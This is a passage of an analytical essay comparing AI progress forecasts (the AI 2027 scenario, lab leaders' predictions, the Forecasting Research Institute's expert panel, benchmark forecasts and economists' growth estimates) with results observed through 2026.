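In August the forecasters added a method that relies less on time horizons. In the simple version, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding at leading companies twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which would take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. If the current speed-up were only 1.2-fold, at the top of METR's unreliable experimental results, the date would be about a year later.

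This method gave similar dates to their time-horizon method and a third method based on company revenue, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Their colleague Brendan Halstead thought the combined model was too confident, and put the chance of an automated coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

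The August update from the AI Futures Project also clarified that its dates now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government slowing it down. Anyone who expects regulation or an agreement between companies to slow it would therefore expect later dates.

### Grading the scenario

The forecasters have twice compared the scenario with actual events. They express the result as a pace, so a development that took eight months instead of the predicted six progressed at 75% of the scenario's speed.

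AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The leading American companies were at most about two months apart, rather than the three to nine months in the scenario. Giving every prediction equal weight raised the estimate of overall pace to between 75% and 84%.

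The scenario got one of its worst grades for how much AI was speeding up AI research, mostly because the forecasters had set their starting point too high. They published the scenario before METR reported that AI tools had made experienced programmers slower, and they later lowered their estimate for early 2025. The scenario had AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues later calculated a similar figure, 1.7 times, from METR's assessment of Anthropic, though the two figures don't measure exactly the same thing.

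By August the pace had risen to between 70% and 90%. The forecasters thought their chapter on early 2026, about the automation of coding, had been very accurate. The next chapter was less accurate. It describes the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects and making computing power a high priority, but the forecasters saw no sign of this. Their prediction that Chinese models would lag six months behind was close to the observed gap of about seven, but they had expected the leading company's security to be much better than it was.

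These grades are self-assigned, but FutureSearch (2026) provides a partial outside check. Its forecasters had considered the scenario far-fetched and expected later dates because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. A year later, they found many of the scenario's specific predictions "scarily close" to reality.

The grades support the forecasters' view of how fast AI was improving, but they provide little evidence about an intelligence explosion. The chapters on 2025 and 2026 mostly continue trends already visible, and the explosion begins only with the superhuman coder in March 2027. In August the forecasters calculated that progress at 75% of the scenario's pace would delay even an automated coder, a somewhat easier milestone, until mid-2027.

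### Forecasts from the laboratories

In November 2026, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg uses the term for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do.

Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, roughly between late 2028 and late 2029, according to The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (2026). He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Very few people could do that, so his later date doesn't conflict with Legg's.

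Anthropic has published an even earlier forecast, that AI will match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* estimated the chance of this at about 6%.

Both companies benefit when people expect rapid progress, and Legg and Hassabis also know about systems that outsiders haven't seen. Neither of their definitions requires businesses to have adopted the AI. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore accept Legg's 65% and still expect the economic transformation to take decades.

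### Where the camps part

The camps disagree most about whether AI can take over research itself, including the choice of experiments. AI already speeds up research, but people still make many of the important choices. If people must keep making them, progress will stay closer to the fivefold speed-up that the scenario expects from a superhuman coder than to the larger speed-ups that follow. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging which research ideas would work. These results are evidence for the scenario, but they come from tasks with checkable answers, and much of a researcher's judgement concerns questions that nobody can check for months.

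Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect superintelligence to overcome most practical obstacles to adoption, for example by designing factories and directing the people who build them. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect laws, safety testing and the habits of organisations to keep limiting how fast AI is adopted. The estimates for humanoid robots suggest that even a very capable designer would need time to expand the supply of parts.

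The AI 2027 forecasters could be right about research and their critics right about adoption. AI in late 2026 fits this description fairly well. It has solved famous mathematical problems and sped up AI research, but most hospitals, factories and building sites work much as they did before.

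## Expert forecasts of 2025 and 2026 against what happened

*AI 2027* came from a small group who mostly expected fast progress. Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a much larger and more varied group about AI every month. Most of their forecasts of AI's abilities that can already be checked were too low. But a high test score is very different from outperforming professionals in every office job, so the same people could still be right to expect AGI around 2050.

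### A standing panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, has about 340 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The institute also questions 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public, whose answers it weights to match the population. Not everyone answers every survey. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) covers 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

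The institute surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can tell whether experts have changed their minds or the sample has changed, which is much harder with the AI Impacts surveys. Members also explain their forecasts in writing. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.7 million words of these explanations from the first three waves. About half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

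Forecasts varied little by profession. The institute ran 408 comparisons between pairs of professions and found 32 statistically significant differences, when chance alone would produce about 20. Economists were not noticeably more sceptical than people in the AI industry.

### Votes and probabilities

In the first wave, members read three scenarios for what AI might be able to do at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it writes prize-worthy novels, compresses years of research into days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. The institute asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario, which the institute at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

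Critics, including the physicist who had examined the AI 2027 model, objected that a vote share is not a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure the candidate will win.

Suppose an expert thinks the rapid scenario has a 10% chance. If it happens, the expert expects 90% of the panel to recognise it. If it doesn't, the expert still expects 15% to choose it, because people judge the same AI differently. The average share is then

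0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15% = 22.5%

This expert could answer 23% while believing the chance is 10%. Another expert with the same beliefs might answer 15%, the single most likely result. The answers therefore can't be converted back into probabilities.

By early December 2025 the institute had corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. One of the report's authors defended the format, arguing that someone has to decide whether a loose description came true and that a future vote lets the institute reward accurate answers. This is a sensible way to settle a question with no objective answer, but the resulting figure is a forecast of panelists' opinions.

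Critics also thought the slow scenario assumed too much progress. In it, AI handles about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots load dishwashers in some homes. Anyone who expected less had to choose this scenario anyway. In mathematics, however, AI surpassed the slow scenario within a year, although the scenario had AI still rarely finding new solutions to difficult problems in 2030. Household robots remain unreliable as of December 2026, so the scenario may be too optimistic about them.

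### AGI around 2050

The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. This time the institute did ask for a probability, the chance that before 2100 more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as an AI system on the market that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
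- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that it will happen. Assuming it does, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance and, on the same assumption, a 50% chance by 2047.

The experts' forecasts therefore imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, which is the 80% chance that it comes at all multiplied by the 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it does. By the same rough reasoning, the overall probability reaches 50% in the late 2050s, not in 2050. Adamczewski recommends giving two points of a forecast instead of one median year, to show the uncertainty. In that form, the experts' forecast is about 20% by 2039 and 80% by 2100.

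Another problem with the wording is that AI could meet the definition years before most members agreed that it had. There is also no practical way to hold the vote, because the institute plans to run the panel only until 2028 and hardly any of its present members will be alive in 2100.

The institute also repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about AI's impact by 2040. Members answered on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and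 11% lowered theirs by more than one level.

Level 9 is close to what other forecasters call transformative AI. Experts gave a 35% chance, on average, that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040, but only a roughly 20% chance of AGI by about then. These forecasts are compatible because AI could transform society while still doing some office work badly.

Later waves covered AI's dangers and benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%.

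The median forecaster among the experts and superforecasters also gave an even chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models, but it came close to the event in the forecast.

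### Coding and long tasks

In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score AI would achieve on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the forecast for 2030.

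The test had only 15 problems, so the miss is less dramatic than it sounds. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that when the survey opened, four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that could solve a fifth of all such problems might well get five of the 15 right by luck. The institute will still count the result as at least 33%, however later models do on newer problems.

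Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) gives an even higher score for the end of 2025, 53%, which would be eight of 15 problems. Todd, a writer who joined the panel in August 2025, had forecast 23% for the end of 2026. The median expert's forecast was much too low by either score.

The forecast of time horizons took longer to go wrong. When the April survey opened, the best AI could complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a skilled person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, while superforecasters expected 3.5 hours and the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. In less than three weeks, the measured horizon had risen by most of the amount that experts expected over eight months.

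The same experts expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2030. Together, their answers imply a strange path in which the time horizon more than doubles in the last eight months of 2026 and then takes three or four years to more than double again. If the horizon instead kept doubling every 4.5 months, as the AI 2027 forecasters had estimated, it would go from 3 hours 6 minutes to eight hours by about November 2026. At half that speed, it would reach eight hours in mid-2027. Superforecasters expected 2028, which is closer but still later than the trend implies.

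The coding forecasts follow the same pattern. One problem in 15 is about 7%, so experts expected the score to double in roughly a year, then grow about two and a half times over the next four years. In both cases, the median expert saw that AI was improving quickly but assumed it would soon slow down.

### Mathematics and forecasting

No forecasts have held up worse than those about mathematics. In the summer of 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 81% or more, and a quarter gave 30% or less. If the yearly chance of a first solution stayed constant until one was found, a 60% chance over 15 years would mean about 6% in the first year.

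By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved the first of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, in September 2026. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Luck is a poor explanation for these results, because AI solved hundreds of other open problems in the same autumn. A single surprise would not have proved the forecast unreasonable, since events with a 6% chance sometimes happen.

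Todd did no better, giving a 7% chance by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. Todd reports that researchers surveyed in December 2024 for AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem of this kind.

AI also improved faster than forecast on FrontierMath, a test of extremely hard math problems with checkable answers. Of the panel's experts, 23% expected AI to have largely mastered it by the end of 2030, as did 6% of the public. Todd forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026. The best score was about 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

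Experts also disagreed about when AI would match the best human forecasters. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reported that Silver expected this in 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it in one or two. According to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably matched skilled forecasters on the institute's own test. De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now works with a company that makes AI forecasters, so he has a stake in the subject, but he has also publicly reversed that earlier view.

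"Drawn level" means that the difference was not statistically significant, which does not prove equality. On the other hand, one reader complained in 2025 that the institute compared a single model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. That median is usually more accurate than one member of the crowd, so AI faced a harder test than matching one good forecaster.

Summaries of these surveys should also be read carefully. After the institute described superforecasters' views on this question in February 2026, Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that "bullish" was the wrong word and that the full report was more nuanced than the blog post. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its complaint resembles the earlier one about votes and probabilities, which the institute accepted.

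### People with short timelines

The panel's experts were too cautious about benchmarks, but another group's forecasts were much closer. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, about 420 people made forecasts for 2025 on the website AI Digest. Most were junior, and many were interested in AI safety. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

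| Measure | When the survey opened | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: AI research tasks (1 = expert standard) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
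| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecast for FrontierMath looks very accurate, but most participants could take a recent jump in scores into account. OpenAI's o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24% while the survey was open, and AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* indicates that about two-thirds of the participants answered after that.

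Participants were furthest off on revenue, which they underestimated even though they were probably more optimistic about AI than almost anyone. The survey's starting figure was out of date, since the three companies were already earning about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. But many participants expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling from $6.4 billion gives only $19 billion, whereas revenue grew almost fivefold.

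Participants who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected it later. The later group did very slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. Epoch AI explains that people can agree about benchmarks and disagree about what they mean. It gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who disagree less about how fast scores will rise than about how much high scores indicate that human-level AI is near.

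The AI Futures Project drew a different lesson. The group had a median of 2030 for HLMI and was about right on benchmarks, but by the project's own account, people with later dates did equally well, so the benchmark results don't favour 2030 over those later dates. The two organisations also define the target differently. The project counts only cognitive tasks, while Epoch AI's definition covers every task and seems to include robotics. An expert who doubts that robots will have good hands by 2030 could give very different dates for the two definitions.

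### Who was too slow

Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts in October 2026 and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, and AI experts less so. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, Todd suggests that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

Some of the clearest underestimates were again of revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July. Even AI 2027 predicted that the largest company would be earning only $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd instead overestimated revenue, with a median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year.

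Todd attributes his errors to two causes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how low scores grow. When a score grows by a constant factor, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so if a forecaster adds two points a year instead of doubling the score, the forecasts will soon be far too low.

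His review is persuasive about the direction of the errors, but it is not independent, because he chose which forecasts to include and his own were among them. Many of the misses also share a cause. A model that reasons better will do better on coding tests, mathematics tests and long software tasks at the same time, so five low forecasts are closer to one mistake than to five separate ones.

Forecasters were already underestimating progress in language models in 2022. That year the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters, and 38 of its short-term questions had answers by mid-2025. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups equally accurate overall. On AI, both groups predicted lower scores on three well-known tests than language models achieved, and superforecasters were further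 off, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

Forecasters have underestimated only some aspects of AI. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that participants set benchmark scores too low but expected too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. In Todd's review, most forecasters rightly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. They had forecast that 4% of work would be done with AI's help at the end of 2025, and the actual share was higher but still small, at 5.7%.

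Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that Kokotajlo's technical predictions from 2021 held up, but the political and cultural ones mostly didn't. A forecaster can often predict a capability by extending a line on a logarithmic graph, but can't predict what a government will do that way. Nardo expects governments and markets to shape AI more from now on.

### From tests to paid work

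The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has written that AI models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the slower rate people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thought the results for 2025 mostly supported this, except for revenue.

The Remote Labor Index is now another exception. The best score on its freelance projects, all jobs that clients had paid for, rose sixteenfold, from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Anthropic's table gives about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the sixteenfold rise depends on a single model, but 21% would still be an eightfold rise.

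Scores like this usually follow an S-curve, because they can't exceed 100%. One way to extend the curve is to project the odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds rose from about 1 to 39 to about 7 to 10, a factor of 27 in 13 months. If they kept growing at that rate, AI would match professionals on 90% of the projects by about September 2027.

Two data points are too few for a reliable extrapolation. A freelance project is also easier to hand over than most jobs, because it comes with a description of what the client wants and ends with something the client can inspect. An office manager has to notice problems that nobody has described, remember what was agreed last year and persuade colleagues to cooperate. AI could reach 90% on the index and still fall short of the panel's definition of AGI, which covers every office occupation. However, a score that high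 would make it hard to argue that AI is impressive but not useful.

### What a miss implies for 2050

The simplest argument for an earlier date is that the panel underestimated the speed of progress. Its median date for AGI was 2050, which was 24 years away in 2026. If progress is 1.5 times as fast as members assumed, 24 years become 16 and the date becomes 2042. At twice the assumed speed it is 2038, and at three times, 2034. The forecasts on coding and long tasks support this argument, because experts expected a slowdown that did not come. If they based the 2050 date on the same expected slowdown, it is wrong for the same reason.

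The members also answered in the spring. They had not seen AI solve a Millennium Prize problem or complete 40% of a set of freelance projects to a professional standard.

The argument against moving the AGI date rests on how AGI is defined. AI has to outperform strong professionals in *every* non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the occupation that is hardest for AI. The panel's large misses were on tasks that a computer can mark, and progress on those may be weak evidence of progress in the hardest occupation. Epoch AI warns that even RE-Bench, which tests AI research, consists of tidy tasks with quick feedback, unlike real research on millions of lines of code. A forecaster who always thought benchmarks were a poor guide to AGI can therefore accept all these misses and keep the same date.

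How much that person should change their forecast depends on how likely the results were under each view. Suppose someone gives a 25% chance to a fast view, with AGI in the mid-2030s, and 75% to a slow view, with AGI around 2060, which is odds of 1 to 3. If the results of 2026 were three times as likely under the fast view, the odds become even and the fast view rises to 50%. If the results were equally likely under both views, the probabilities stay the same.

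Epoch AI found that people with short and long timelines did equally well, which suggests that the benchmark results of 2025 hardly favoured either side. But in that survey a long timeline meant any date after 2030, and nine in ten participants expected HLMI by 2040. The finding compares people who said dates such as 2028 with people who said 2035, and provides almost no evidence about people who say 2050. The panel has a larger share of such people, and its median forecasts for coding were far too low.

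The results of 2026 also go beyond benchmarks. Customers pay for AI because they find it useful, and the freelance projects were work that clients had paid people to do. Sceptics who said in 2025 that benchmarks would rise while useful work lagged behind need to explain both findings. These results justify moving the expected date earlier, probably by at least several years, though the evidence is much too thin to support a particular year. The panel's forecast already allows for much of this shift, with a 20% chance by 2039.

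AI Digest's 2026 survey will be a cleaner test than its 2025 one, because participants had to answer by 25 January, before nearly all of the year's results. If people with short timelines prove clearly more accurate this time, that will be stronger evidence for moving the date than anything in the 2025 scores.

### What economists expect

Early AGI would not necessarily bring rapid economic growth. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. On average, the economists gave a 61% chance of moderate or rapid progress in AI by 2030, but the median forecast in every group was that the American economy would grow 2.5% a year. Official and private forecasts are typically 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

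Karger and colleagues then asked people to assume the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and robots can help in any home or factory. Economists still expected growth of only 3.5%. They expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. Experts overall attributed about half of that fall to AI, or about 10 million lost jobs.

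A few months later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel a similar question about all advanced economies. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives a median forecast of 5% growth in 2050. The panel includes many non-economists and the question covered more countries, so the difference from the earlier forecast doesn't show that experts became more optimistic. The table shows how long an economy takes to double at each rate.

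| Forecast | Annual growth | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Official long-run baseline, US | 1.7% | 41 years |
| Median in every group, US | 2.5% | 28 years |
| Economists, rapid AI progress, US | 3.5% | 20 years |
| LEAP experts, rapid AI progress, advanced economies in 2050 | 5% | 14 years |
| The same experts' one-in-ten case | 10% or more | 7 years or less |

Hanson had expected machines that can do human work to make the world economy double within weeks or months. The panel's median forecast under rapid AI progress is a doubling every 14 years, about the pace he gave for the whole industrial era. By this measure, most experts expect even very capable AI to return rich countries to the fast growth of the past, not to start a new era.

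Economists who forecast ordinary growth cited slow adoption, ageing populations, shortages of infrastructure and the decades that many earlier technologies took to produce economic gains. These reasons are close to the arguments of Brooks and of Narayanan and Kapoor. The growth forecasts have held up so far, unlike those about mathematics, but no economy yet has AI that surpasses people at most work.

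Economists' models differ far more than their median forecasts. In the literature that Karger and colleagues review, Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, while in a model by Anton Korinek, productivity can grow by more than 18% a year after AGI. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they disagree about how highly capable AI would affect it, and much less because they disagree about how soon such AI will arrive. A panel member who moved their AGI forecast from 2050 to 2035 after the results of 2026 could therefore keep the same view of how AGI would affect growth.
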